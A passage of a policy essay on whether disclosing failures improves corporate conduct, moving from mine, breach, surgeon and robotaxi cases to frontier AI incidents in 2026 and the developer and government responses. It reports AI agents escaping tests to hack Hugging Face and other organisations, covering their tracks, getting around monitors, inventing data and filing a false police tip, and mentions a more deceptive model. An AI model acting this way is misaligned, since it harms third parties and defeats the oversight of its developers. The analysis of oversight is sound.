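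The data came from victims' complaints, but victims often do not report the crime and seldom know how it happened. In one survey that Romanosky and colleagues cite, 56 per cent of victims did not know the cause, and only 12 per cent traced it to their dealings with a firm. The comparison between states was also less clear because a company had to notify the residents of any state with a law, wherever it was based. A national retailer that improved its security because of California's law would also have protected customers in states without such a law, which could hide part of the law's effect.

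The study could not separate the effect of better corporate security from that of precautions by consumers, which is a more serious limitation for understanding how firms behave. A person who receives a breach notice can freeze their credit or close an account, and this reduces identity theft even if the company changes nothing. Counting breaches would not have helped, because firms reported many more of them once the law required it.

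After two decades of data breach notification laws, and with nearly every state to compare, researchers still have only weak evidence that publicity made firms take better care of data. *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (2024) describes the question of the laws' effectiveness as "far from settled". Kesari, in *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?*, objects that scholars treat these laws as a single policy even though they differ in who must be notified, who can enforce them, and how likely harm must be before notice is required.

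### Surgeons who chose healthier patients

New York began publishing each hospital's death rate after heart bypass surgery in December 1990, and each surgeon's in 1992. Pennsylvania followed in November 1992. Several early studies found that deaths among New York's bypass patients fell sharply after publication began, and credited the published rates with improving care.

In *Is More Information Better?*, Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003) suspected that surgeons had changed which patients they operated on instead of how they treated them. Earlier researchers had examined only people who received the operation, a group that surgeons help to select. Dranove and colleagues also followed elderly Americans admitted to hospital with a heart attack between 1987 and 1994, because hospitals have little control over who arrives with such an emergency. They compared changes in New York and Pennsylvania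 with those in all other states and, as a check, with those in Connecticut, Maryland and New Jersey alone.

Bypass patients in the two report-card states became healthier relative to those elsewhere, by roughly 4 to 5 per cent on a measure based on their hospital use in the previous year, but heart attack patients did not. Surgeons operated on more people, but the extra operations went to healthier patients, who gained little from them. Among heart attack patients who had been in hospital the year before, readmissions for heart failure rose by about 2.3 percentage points, on a base of 9.4 per cent, and repeat heart attacks by about 0.5 points, on a base of 5.5 per cent. One version of the analysis also found more deaths in this group, while another did not. Hospital spending rose for both healthy and sick patients.

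A surgeon's published death rate can improve while more patients die. In a hypothetical group of 100 patients, 80 are fairly healthy and have a 2 per cent risk of death from surgery. The other 20 are very ill, with a 10 per cent risk of death if they have surgery and a 20 per cent risk if they don't. If the surgeon operates on everyone, 3.6 patients die on average, and the published death rate is 3.6 per cent. If the surgeon declines the 20 sickest, the published rate falls to 2 per cent, but average deaths among all 100 patients rise to 5.6.

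New York and Pennsylvania adjusted the figures in their report cards for how ill patients were, but Dranove and colleagues give several reasons why surgeons might still avoid the sickest. Surgeons can see signs of danger that statisticians cannot. Weak surgeons look most like good ones when they treat easy cases. Because each surgeon performs relatively few operations, a handful of unlucky deaths could ruin a reputation, while a run of good luck would help much less. In a survey from the period, 63 per cent of cardiac surgeons said the report cards had led them to accept only healthier candidates.

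The study covers at most the first four years of each scheme, and Dranove and colleagues warn that the long-run effects could be better, since weak surgeons might eventually improve or leave. They also found one early benefit, as the sickest patients became more likely to be treated at teaching hospitals. Even so, these report cards harmed patients while the official figures appeared to show success.

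### Face analysis and financial filings in AI

One early study of AI products made a similar comparison. In 2019, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini retested face-analysis products from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii, a year after an audit had named all three for making far more errors on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. All three had narrowed the gap, while Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, performed worse than those three. The companies could not avoid the test because anyone could buy access to the products and run it. Better results on a known test do not prove that a product works better everywhere, and two companies are a small comparison group.

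Companies later took more drastic steps for other reasons. In June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, IBM left the general-purpose facial recognition business, and Amazon and Microsoft stopped offering the technology to American police. Meta shut down Facebook's face recognition in November 2021, eight months after a court approved a $650 million privacy settlement. The audit appears to have led companies to repair a product, but they withdrew products when they also faced political or legal pressure.

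The mining result suggests that financial filings could have a similar effect on AI companies, at least those with shareholders. *Whose Risks Count?*, a November 2026 study, partially tests this by matching AI incidents from three public databases to the risks that SEC-registered companies described in their filings. Two language models sorted the incidents and filing passages into 24 types of risk, and a human coder checked samples. For 1,901 incidents, the researchers could compare a filing from before the incident with the next one after it.

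| What the company had told investors about that type of risk | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Described it both before and after the incident | 845 | 44.5% |
| Described it only afterwards | 99 | 5.2% |
| Described it only beforehand | 7 | 0.4% |
| Never described it | 950 | 50.0% |

Companies were much more willing to mention faults in their own systems than harm to society. They had described the relevant risk, before or after the incident, for 67 per cent of system failures but only 2 per cent of incidents such as disinformation or damage to news media. This is probably because a faulty product can lead to lawsuits and lost sales, while no particular person can sue because the public is less informed.

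The share of incidents whose underlying risk companies had never described fell from 68 per cent in 2022 to 26 per cent in the first half of 2026. But companies rarely said more about a risk after an incident. In 45 per cent of the cases where a company had already described the risk, it left the passage unchanged, and in another 44 per cent its edits added nothing about that risk. Of all 1,901 incidents, only 23 led to a revision that mentioned the product or harm involved, and companies themselves reported only 33 of the incidents.

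A company can satisfy its lawyers with a general warning and carry on as before. The study cites earlier research showing the same tendency in cybersecurity. In response to SEC guidance in 2011, companies warned investors about attacks regardless of how exposed they were, so the warnings became less useful for predicting breaches. Mine owners couldn't do this because the law told them which citations to list, but AI companies decide for themselves what investors need to know.

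*Whose Risks Count?* measured what companies wrote, so it cannot show whether any system became safer. It also counted a vague sentence about the right type of risk as disclosure, so half is probably too high an estimate of the share of incidents that companies had properly warned investors about.

### Self-driving cars and the Cruise suspension

Self-driving cars have been under a reporting rule for longer than frontier models have. In June 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) ordered manufacturers and operators to report certain crashes in which an automated driving system or an advanced driver-assistance system was running within 30 seconds of the impact. They had to report the most serious crashes within a day of learning about them, and NHTSA published much of the data. The agency has since amended the order several times. From June 2025 it allowed five days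 for reporting serious crashes and excused driverless-car operators from reporting minor crashes with less than $1,000 of damage.

The order created a public record that had not existed before, so nobody can compare crash reports from before and after it. The reports do not include the miles each company's cars drove, so a large fleet looks more dangerous than a small one. Good monitoring also makes a company look less safe, because a manufacturer whose cars automatically transmit crash data will learn of nearly every collision, while one that relies on customer complaints will learn of few. In 2025, companies stopped having to report some minor crashes, and any comparison across that year must allow for this change.

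On 24 October 2023, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the driverless permits of Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, on the grounds that its cars were unsafe and that it had misrepresented safety information. On 2 October in San Francisco, a human driver had hit a pedestrian and thrown her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car struck her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise told journalists about the collision but not the dragging, and the department said the company had not mentioned the dragging in a meeting with officials either.

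Cruise maintained that it had shown officials the full video. Lawyers hired by the company concluded that employees had tried to, but that a poor internet connection may have kept officials from seeing all of it. They also concluded that nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging aloud. Cruise stopped its driverless service nationwide two days after the suspension, then recalled the software in all 950 of its vehicles. In 2024 it agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million for incomplete crash reports and, in a separate criminal case, admitted submitting a false report. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December.

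The company might have failed even if it had been candid about the crash. Concealment was only one of the department's two reasons for the suspension, and the company might have lost its permit anyway because its car had dragged an injured person. Still, other robotaxi companies had good reason to become more candid, because officials could obtain the video, witnesses had seen the crash, and a regulator could take the cars off the road.

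### Conditions that favour improvement, and whether AI meets them

Disclosure seems to improve conduct when someone outside the firm checks the result, a bad record harms the firm, and the firm cannot easily improve its record without improving its conduct. The four industries differed on these conditions.

| Case | Who recorded failures | Who could impose a cost | How to look better without improving |
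|---|---|---|---|
| Mine records | Federal inspectors, at least twice a year | Investors | Difficult |
| Workplace press releases | Federal inspectors, though most sites went years without a visit | Workers, where unions were strong | Difficult once inspectors arrived |
| Breach notices | The firm itself | Customers and state authorities | Fail to detect the breach |
| Surgeon report cards | State agencies, using hospital data | Patients, insurers and referring doctors | Decline the sickest patients |

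Most control incidents at frontier developers resemble data breaches more than mine violations, because the firm runs the system and keeps the logs. Outside testers and victims find some incidents, but unlike mine inspectors, they do not visit every quarter with the power to inspect everything. Bommasani and colleagues describe the AI industry as systematically opaque in key areas and the science of evaluating models as immature, so inspectors of AI systems would also lack agreed tests like those mine inspectors use.

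Incident counts are also hard to compare between developers. Suppose one developer reports ten control incidents in a million agent runs and another reports three in 10,000. The second reports fewer incidents but has 30 times the rate, which outsiders can calculate only if both publish the number of runs. The runs would also have to be of similar difficulty for the comparison to be fair. A developer that gave its agents only easy, closed tasks during published tests could report a low incident rate, just as a surgeon who operated only on healthier patients could report a low death rate.

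The comparison with surgeons is imperfect because a patient whom a surgeon refuses still has a failing heart, whereas a developer that refuses to give an agent a dangerous task may remove the danger altogether. Safety advocates often want this kind of avoidance, but it does harm when the developer continues the dangerous work less visibly, such as inside the company, or when a less careful competitor takes it over.

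Johnson found that publicity affected nearby firms in the same sector. Publicity about one frontier AI developer could similarly affect the others, because there are few of them, they watch each other closely, and several are based in or near San Francisco. But customers who want a leading model have few alternatives, and some of the largest developers have been private companies, so pressure from customers and public shareholders may be weaker. Skilled researchers may have bargaining power comparable to that of unions, since a developer would struggle to replace them, but no study has tested whether they use it after an incident.

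With so few AI developers, researchers would also struggle to detect an effect the size of the 11 per cent fall found in mines. For a developer with 20 incidents a year, a fall of that size would mean about two fewer. Chance alone can easily change that count by four or five from one year to the next, so a real improvement could go unnoticed for years.

The largest gap concerns the cost of the remedy, because none of the studies measured whether publicity made a firm more willing to take a decisive step. Mine owners corrected violations at a cost of about 1 per cent of revenue, and employers near a publicised offender mostly had to follow safety rules that already applied to them. On the scale used for AI developers, these are procedural or targeted steps. Cruise did stop operating, but only after a regulator had suspended its permits in the state where the crash happened.

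## What developers did after the incidents disclosed in 2026

In the second half of 2026, OpenAI paused training twice, withheld its leading model's strongest cyber tools from most customers, and cancelled the release of that model's successor. The dates it published show roughly what outsiders knew when it took most of these steps. Publicity about an incident cannot have caused a step that OpenAI took before the publicity began, although fear of publicity might have.

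### The attack on Hugging Face

The Hugging Face attack happened while OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking ability. According to OpenAI's summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on 26 August, one of the company's teams had noticed in late May that an agent was using the internet and exchanging messages without permission. The managers who dealt with a related outage in early July did not know how much the agents were communicating. Engineers repaired the immediate faults, the tests resumed within days, and the attack began on 11 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded from the company's technical report that OpenAI had missed several signs and failed to act on them.

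Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. On 19 July, an internal security alert at OpenAI flagged unusual activity, and the company began stopping the tests. On 20 July it connected the activity to Hugging Face and shut down a service it used for training, as Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports. It told the public on 21 July.

OpenAI was therefore already stopping work, in response to its own alert, before it announced anything. This is weak evidence of unusual caution, because by then the agents were also inside OpenAI's network, and almost any company would try to stop an intruder there. But the order of events shows that OpenAI was not waiting for public criticism. Willison (2026) reports in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI did not yet know it was responsible for the attack in the news when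 it asked Hugging Face, a victim, to revoke some credentials. It found out when it learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them.

On 28 July, OpenAI (2026) updated its first announcement to say that it had deactivated and encrypted the research model mainly responsible, which it had never meant to release. It also said that agents had used four accounts at four other services during the same incident. More details followed at a security conference on 5 August.

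On 26 August OpenAI published a 37-page technical report, and METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page independent one. OpenAI had asked METR and Redwood to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period covers the attack but leaves out the signs in May and everything OpenAI decided after 13 July. Outsiders rely mostly on OpenAI's account of whether it could have stopped earlier and why it later stopped as much as it did.

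### The August pause

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. Reinforcement learning is a stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks. OpenAI was also holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run until smaller runs had produced more evidence that the models behaved as intended. Other research and work on customer products continued.

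OpenAI's slowdown went well beyond containing the attack and came after the attack had become public, so publicity could have contributed. But OpenAI said it slowed down both because of the attack and because of early evidence that its forthcoming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI had announced this possibility on 7 August and immediately extended its monitoring of Astra.

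Such a policy can lead to restrictions without any scandal. In June 2025, OpenAI strengthened safeguards and expanded testing as its models approached a lower threshold for biology. Astra would probably have faced extra precautions even without the Hugging Face attack. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), the company limited those tools to a small group of testers and accepted that this would also hinder some legitimate defensive work. Because that restriction follows from what the model could do, it is little evidence of how the July publicity affected OpenAI.

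OpenAI said that the new security work had come at "great cost" but gave no total. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) cites experts who said the computing used to investigate the attack probably cost between $4 million and $15 million, excluding the delay to research. Permanent monitoring may cost more than a pause, though it attracts less attention. OpenAI expects monitoring to add roughly 20 per cent to the computing used by the work it monitors, which over a year equals 73 extra days of that work.

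OpenAI's monitoring system now alerts staff when an agent appears to have crossed a critical security boundary. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. An engineer who wanted to stop a run might previously have had to show that the danger was real, but the new rule puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue. This reduces the blame that an employee risks for an unnecessary stop, at least inside the company.

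### The September pause and the cancelled release

In September, a configuration error gave one of OpenAI's research models limited internet access. OpenAI contained the incident and halted training and evaluation of its most capable models. The company resumed training on 1 October, with internet access barred, and announced the resumption on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

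Reports conflict on when the model escaped, and therefore on how soon afterwards OpenAI paused training. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the escape to 2 September. According to OpenAI's statement, quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, training resumed 11 days after the pause began, which would put the start of the pause on 20 September. Other press reports date the escape to 20 September too, so NDTV's date may be a misprint. If it is correct, OpenAI paused training 18 days after the escape.

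The same company had received similar warnings before the July attack became public, so what it did then can be compared with this pause. Such comparisons are rare in this subject.

| Warning | What the public knew | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May: a team sees an agent using the internet without permission | Nothing | Failed to escalate the warning effectively |
| Early July: agents cause an outage | Nothing | Repaired the faults and resumed tests within days |
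| September: a research model briefly gains limited internet access | The July attack and several later incidents | Stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days |

OpenAI responded far more strongly to the third warning, although the incident was apparently less serious than the outage. Deterrence could explain this, but so could other factors. OpenAI now knew that unauthorised internet access could end in an attack on another company, which it would have learned even if the attack had stayed secret. It also had better monitoring and a more capable model to worry about. The comparison is therefore good evidence that the company became more willing to stop, but much weaker evidence that publicity was the reason.

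Publicity may have mattered because OpenAI made public promises after July. On 6 September, it wrote that it would slow or stop development whenever it could not sufficiently protect its systems, and cited the August pause as proof. Two weeks later, after a similar escape, continuing development would have contradicted a statement that journalists could look up. A confidential promise to a regulator would have created less pressure.

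OpenAI used the pause to have teams of agents try to break out of its research environments. They succeeded in several ways, and the company then fixed the weaknesses. It also disclosed a flaw in Brotli, a widely used program for compressing data, so other organisations benefited too. On 22 October, METR and Redwood published a pilot review from earlier in the year that found further weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI told METR and Redwood it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not checked this.

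On 28 September, while training was still on hold, OpenAI cancelled the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, reportedly said that the model had done poorly on alignment tests and was more deceptive, according to Voice of Sikkim's *David Robinson OpenAI Resignation*. The warning came from the company's own tests, as no victim or journalist had exposed a failure of this model. OpenAI's decision to cancel the release over these results and explain why is some evidence against the view that scandals mainly taught it to avoid looking for problems.

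OpenAI also had a commercial reason to cancel. The Standard's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info* reports that the company had found the model frequently ignored instructions, which customers would also have disliked. The day after the cancellation, OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol, an update of a different model, at one-fifth of Astra's price. Because OpenAI had another product ready, the cancellation probably cost it less than withholding its only new model would have.

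### The other developers

Anthropic halted outside evaluations of its models' hacking ability on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement. On 30 July it disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during cybersecurity evaluations. The halt therefore came a week before Anthropic faced any public criticism over these cases.

The two-day interval suggests that Anthropic learned from a competitor's public failure, since its own tests carried a similar risk. But Anthropic may already have found something alarming in its logs by 23 July, and the dates alone don't show which came first. If OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to check its logs, then publicity about one company led another to look for incidents it might otherwise have missed, which would be a direct counterexample to the chilling argument.

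Google, by contrast, waited nearly two months to tell the public that its Gemini model had broken into the three companies during a test conducted by an outside laboratory, according to Fischer and Presta. If that figure and TechRadar's four months from event to confirmation are both right, Google learned of the intrusions in about July, when the Hugging Face attack was already in the news. It disclosed them only after *The Wall Street Journal* asked. Press accounts of the disclosure do not mention a pause.

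Meta's response is harder to classify. TechRadar included the company in its tally, but a count does not show when Meta detected an incident, whom it told or whether it stopped anything.

OpenAI's record after July was mixed. On 4 September, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported that OpenAI's agents had left about 17,000 posts on a little-used German wiki for software developers. The next day OpenAI admitted that it had not disclosed the episode and promised rules for reporting such behaviour, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). On 16 September it said it would now investigate and report "misalignment", or AI actions that go against human intentions, according to Mother Jones. Around that time, OpenAI disclosed six cases in which models had covered up mistakes, invented data or moved files onto the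 open internet.

The wiki episode is the clearest case in 2026 of publicity changing what a developer did. Outsiders revealed something the company had left out, and within a day the company admitted the omission and promised a remedy. The remedy was procedural and much less disruptive than a pause.

Fischer and Presta write that after OpenAI discovered one of its agents had breached an Australian Medicare statistics portal, it waited a month to tell the government and then emailed a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologised and said it should have shared preliminary findings before finishing its investigation. Accounts of the harm differ. Fischer and Presta describe a statistics portal, while a BBC report carried in *Rogue Anthropic AI agent files fabricated homicide tip with US police* (2026) says the agent reached private data.

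The table brings the main cases together. Google's dates for detection and publication are estimates from the two intervals above.

| Case | Event | Detected | Affected party told | Made public | What prompted publication | Developer's main step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Hugging Face | From 11 July | 19 July | 20 or 21 July | 16 July by the victim, 21 July by OpenAI | Victim's announcement | Model deactivated, training paused for two weeks |
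| OpenAI: wiki | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | 4 September by researchers, 5 September by OpenAI | Outside report | New rules for disclosure |
| OpenAI: Medicare portal | 84 days before notice | About a month before notice | By email | September | Unclear | Apology |
| OpenAI: September escape | Probably 20 September | Unclear | Unclear | By 27 September | Company statement | Training paused for 11 days |
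| Anthropic: three organisations | Before 30 July | Before 30 July | Unclear | 30 July | Company's own review | Outside cyber evaluations halted on 23 July |
| Anthropic: Philadelphia police | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October | 9 October | Company's own report | Testing process ended |
| Google: three companies | May | About July | Unclear | About September | Newspaper inquiry | None reported |

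### Whether companies disclosed less after July

Developers reported incidents more often after the Hugging Face attack, which suggests that the reaction to it did not frighten them into silence. OpenAI followed its account of the attack with the six cases of misalignment, and on 25 September it disclosed that its agents had interacted in unexpected ways with several US government websites. By 23 October it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Anthropic's October report covered several kinds of unintended action, including the false tip in Philadelphia.

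OpenAI and Anthropic both kept disclosing incidents despite some legal risk, although either may have left information out of what it published. A nonprofit group, Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, and OpenAI called the lawsuit "completely without merit", according to The Pulse of NH. Anthropic told Philadelphia police that its AI model had submitted a false homicide tip. Submitting the tip might have been a crime had a human done it, because Pennsylvania law generally makes it a misdemeanour for "a person" to knowingly give the police false information, according to CNA's *Anthropic AI model submits false homicide tip to Philadelphia police website* (2026).

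The delays show no clear trend. OpenAI identified itself two days after its own alert in July, but it took about a month to notify Australia. Anthropic took nine days to tell the Philadelphia police. These are three cases at two companies, and they differ in how hard it was to work out what had happened and whom to contact.

The long gaps between event and detection are even harder to interpret, because a company that starts searching its old logs will report longer delays. If it searches the past six months of logs in a single day and finds incidents spread evenly across them, the average delay for those incidents will be three months, even if its new monitoring catches every later incident within an hour. A company that never searches its old logs will have no such delays to report. The 72-day delay in the Philadelphia case shows that Anthropic's monitoring was poor in July, but it may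 also show that the company's searches had improved by September.

Outsiders continued to uncover information the companies had not disclosed. Researchers exposed the wiki episode, and a newspaper exposed Google's. According to The Standard, the security firm Asymmetric Security reported on 1 October that OpenAI's agents had gained unauthorised access to government websites and covered their tracks. Six days earlier, OpenAI had said it did not consider its agents' actions on US government websites to be breaches. The two firms may have been describing different sites, but the contrast is a reason not to judge an incident's severity by the developer's description alone.

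The largest gap is between what companies investigate and what they publish. According to Mother Jones, Axios reported in late September that OpenAI and Anthropic were looking into tens of thousands of events in which models had got around monitors or other safeguards. Most were not public, and none of the non-public events was known to have caused tangible harm, according to Axios' sources. If "tens of thousands" means 20,000, the 30 or so public accounts that TechRadar counted amount to about one for every 670 events.

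That ratio makes the companies look more secretive than they were. One account can cover thousands of events, as the wiki report did, and many of the events came from tests in which the companies encouraged models to misbehave. Publishing each one separately would bury the serious cases. But nobody outside the companies can check how they chose the 30, so disclosure may still have discouraged them from reporting the most embarrassing events, even though the number of reports grew. The numbers do rule out the simpler prediction that companies would stop looking for incidents, since they were examining more events than they could explain.

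### The dismissals and resignation at OpenAI

On 1 October, OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three researchers, whom *The Wall Street Journal* identified as Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. At least two of them worked on safety. The company said an investigation had found that they "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", including in work that involved an outside evaluator of AI models.

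The three researchers disputed this in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. Korbak said the company told him he was fired for how he communicated with METR, which it had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack, and that talking to METR was part of his job. Balesni had been working with other companies to ensure that AI models can still be monitored, and the letter said he removed sensitive details before sharing material. OpenAI replied that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" but gave no details of what the researchers had shared, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*.

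Without those details, it is impossible to tell who is right. A company that gives an outside investigator access to its systems has good reason to control what staff share, especially when the material describes security flaws. But even if OpenAI's account is accurate, the dismissals may lead employees who don't know exactly what the three did wrong to tell METR as little as possible. The researchers warned that the company's messages about their departure had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

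Until October, OpenAI staff had been unusually free to criticise the company. On 11 September, Korbak wrote that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and very happy to be allowed to say so. If such posts became rare after October, or if outside evaluators reported that staff had stopped answering questions, that would be evidence that staff had become more reluctant to speak openly.

David Robinson, who had overseen the safety reports for 12 of OpenAI's major model releases, made his resignation public in an essay in *The Atlantic* on 3 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), no connection with the dismissals was reported. Robinson objected to OpenAI's practice of releasing systems, finding faults and then improving the safeguards. He argued that this "guarantees periodic failures" and that the failures were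 growing as models became more capable. He wanted developers to work more like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with several layers of protection, and thought the incentive to do so would have to come from outside the companies.

His criticism applies to much of what OpenAI did after July. The company improved its monitoring, its isolation of tests and its rules for stopping, but only after a failure had shown each to be inadequate. Publicity can speed up such repairs without making a company anticipate the next failure. OpenAI answered that it already pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down, and by October it could cite examples.

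At least one OpenAI employee, Joshua Achiam, publicly agreed with Robinson. He called the core of the critique "substantial and correct", in remarks quoted by the newsletter thezvi. The dismissals therefore probably had not silenced everyone, though a well-known employee may take risks that a junior one would not.

### Other explanations for the pauses

The severity of the July attack can explain OpenAI's first response, and it probably made the August pause longer. It does not explain the September pause, which followed a limited, quickly contained escape, or why OpenAI had done so little in early July, when its agents had already caused an outage.

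Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI, resigned in September, warning that leading developers were "gambling with our lives", and employees of several companies then spoke out. These public protests came after the August pause but before the September pause and the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra, so they could have influenced only the later decisions. Private pressure from staff could have influenced all of the decisions without outsiders seeing it.

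Rising capability could explain more of what developers did. OpenAI cited it in August, and it was the stated reason for restricting Astra's cyber tools. An escape is also more dangerous when the model is more capable, so a sensible company would stop sooner in September than in May even if the Hugging Face incident had never become public. But capability cannot be the whole explanation, because OpenAI shut down a training service on 20 July, more than two weeks before it announced that Astra might be at the Critical level.

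The planned share sales at OpenAI and Anthropic could have encouraged or discouraged pauses, since investors might reward a reputation for caution or punish delays to new products. A company pausing mainly to impress investors would presumably announce the pause immediately and publicize it widely. But OpenAI announced the August pause only after it had happened, and it revealed the end of the September pause three weeks late.

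OpenAI and Anthropic, which both needed new investors, published long accounts and described what they had stopped. Google, whose shares were already publicly traded, confirmed its incident only when a newspaper asked. Companies may therefore disclose more when they are preparing to sell shares, but three companies are far too few to separate that effect from differences in culture or in the incidents themselves. If share sales were the main reason for candour, OpenAI and Anthropic should publish less once they have sold their shares.

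## What governments did after the incidents disclosed in 2026

By early December 2026, legislators and officials in the United States, the European Union and Australia had responded to the year's incidents with bills, hearings, reviews and formal questions. No government was known to have ordered a developer to stop a system because of an incident. Some of the responses had begun before the incidents they seemed to address became public.

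The table places each step on the scale of interventions. A bill counts as procedural until it becomes law, because every system keeps operating while legislators debate the bill.

| Date in 2026 | Government | Step | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 21 July | US | Federal Trade Commission (FTC) begins an inquiry into AI developers | Targeted |
| 23 July | US | House members introduce the AI Kill Switch Act and the FRONTIER Act | Procedural |
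| August | Australia | Parliament sets up a committee on AI | Procedural |
| Late August | EU | AI Office sends its first requests for information | Targeted |
| September | Australia | Government commissions a review of the Medicare breach | Procedural |
| 29 September | US | President Trump and six companies sign a voluntary accord | Procedural |
| 30 September | US | Senate subcommittee holds a hearing on rogue agents | Procedural |
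| About 1 October | US | Senators Hawley and Murphy introduce a liability bill | Procedural |
| 4 October | US | Trump announces the Super Intelligence Force | Procedural |
| 9 October | US | The task force demands immediate disclosure of incidents | Procedural |
| 16 October | US | NIST, NSA and CISA publish voluntary practices | Procedural |
| 6 November | EU | AI Office sends OpenAI and Anthropic further questions | Targeted |
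| 10 November | Australia | Government accepts the review's 18 recommendations | Procedural |

### Bills in Congress

Two days after OpenAI said that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. The bill would require developers of the most expensive AI systems to keep the ability to shut them down, and to report certain incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days. The department could order a slowdown or shutdown after consulting the Commerce Department and intelligence officials, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). A developer that defied an emergency order would face a penalty of up to $20 million a day, a serious threat even to a very large company when compared with the $1 million fines in California's reporting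 law.

The bill probably would not have applied to the attack that its sponsors cited. It covers only systems that a company offers to others, and only incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". OpenAI's agents were taking a test when they carried out the attack, and the company had never released the model mainly responsible. Perhaps the sponsors had most of the text ready and used the news as an occasion to introduce it, as Kingdon's account of policymaking would predict. They also cited a government action that did not involve an incident. The Commerce Department had used export controls to restrict access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, because of their hacking ability, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI’s Recent Cyber Incident Has House Lawmakers Eyeing An ‘AI Kill Switch’*.

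Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, criticised the bill in *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (Reason, 2026). He said that by most accounts OpenAI's system had done what OpenAI directed it to do, and that the breach did not justify a shutdown power. He also expected companies to aim for whatever minimum the government set instead of competing on safety. His description of the attack is too generous, because OpenAI had directed its agents to hack a closed test and they hacked another company. He also does not mention that the bill would give developers a reason to withhold evidence, since the department that received their incident reports would also order the shutdowns of their products. American aviation regulators deliberately gave those two jobs to different agencies.

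On the same day, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act, a broader bill on the oversight of frontier AI. It was based on a draft they had released in June, so the attack could have affected its timing but not its main ideas. As introduced, the bill would have stopped states from imposing new obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, so it might have blocked some of the state reporting rules that the attack made more attractive.

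By November, Trahan was rewriting the bill. Under her outline of 19 November, states could keep stricter laws, and the bill would override only weaker ones. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the new version would also expand incident reporting. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and no new text had appeared by 26 November. The incidents disclosed since July may explain the rewriting, but Democrats had also won both chambers of Congress since then and needed less Republican support.

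A later bill fits the incidents better because it covers hacking by AI agents, and OpenAI was measuring its agents' ability to hack when they escaped. *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reports that Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, had introduced the AI Agent Accountability Act by 1 October. The bill would apply the main federal law against hacking to anyone who knowingly runs an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage. Developers would face civil and criminal liability if they neglected reasonable safeguards when they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack (MeriTalk, *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*).

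Because of the words "had reason to know," a developer could not avoid liability just by leaving its agents untested, so it would gain less by not looking for problems. The bill would also let federal and state attorneys general ask a court to block a developer's or operator's conduct. However, Murphy said that negligent executives would face prison. That risk would give company lawyers a strong reason to limit what engineers write down.

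Hawley also opposes an antitrust exemption that would let AI companies work together on safety. He suspects that the companies want to collude and write their own rules. He may be right, but such an exemption could also make it legally safer for competitors to agree on a joint pause.

None of these bills was close to becoming law. In mid-September, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that Hawley and Senator Richard Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on another AI bill. The next day, *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that Congress had essentially run out of time to act before the November elections. The Kill Switch Act was still with the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November. Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected to their fourth-ranking post, wanted the House to pass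 it before 3 January, when unfinished bills lapse. Another committee had received a bill to protect AI whistleblowers in May 2025 and had not yet debated it in detail.

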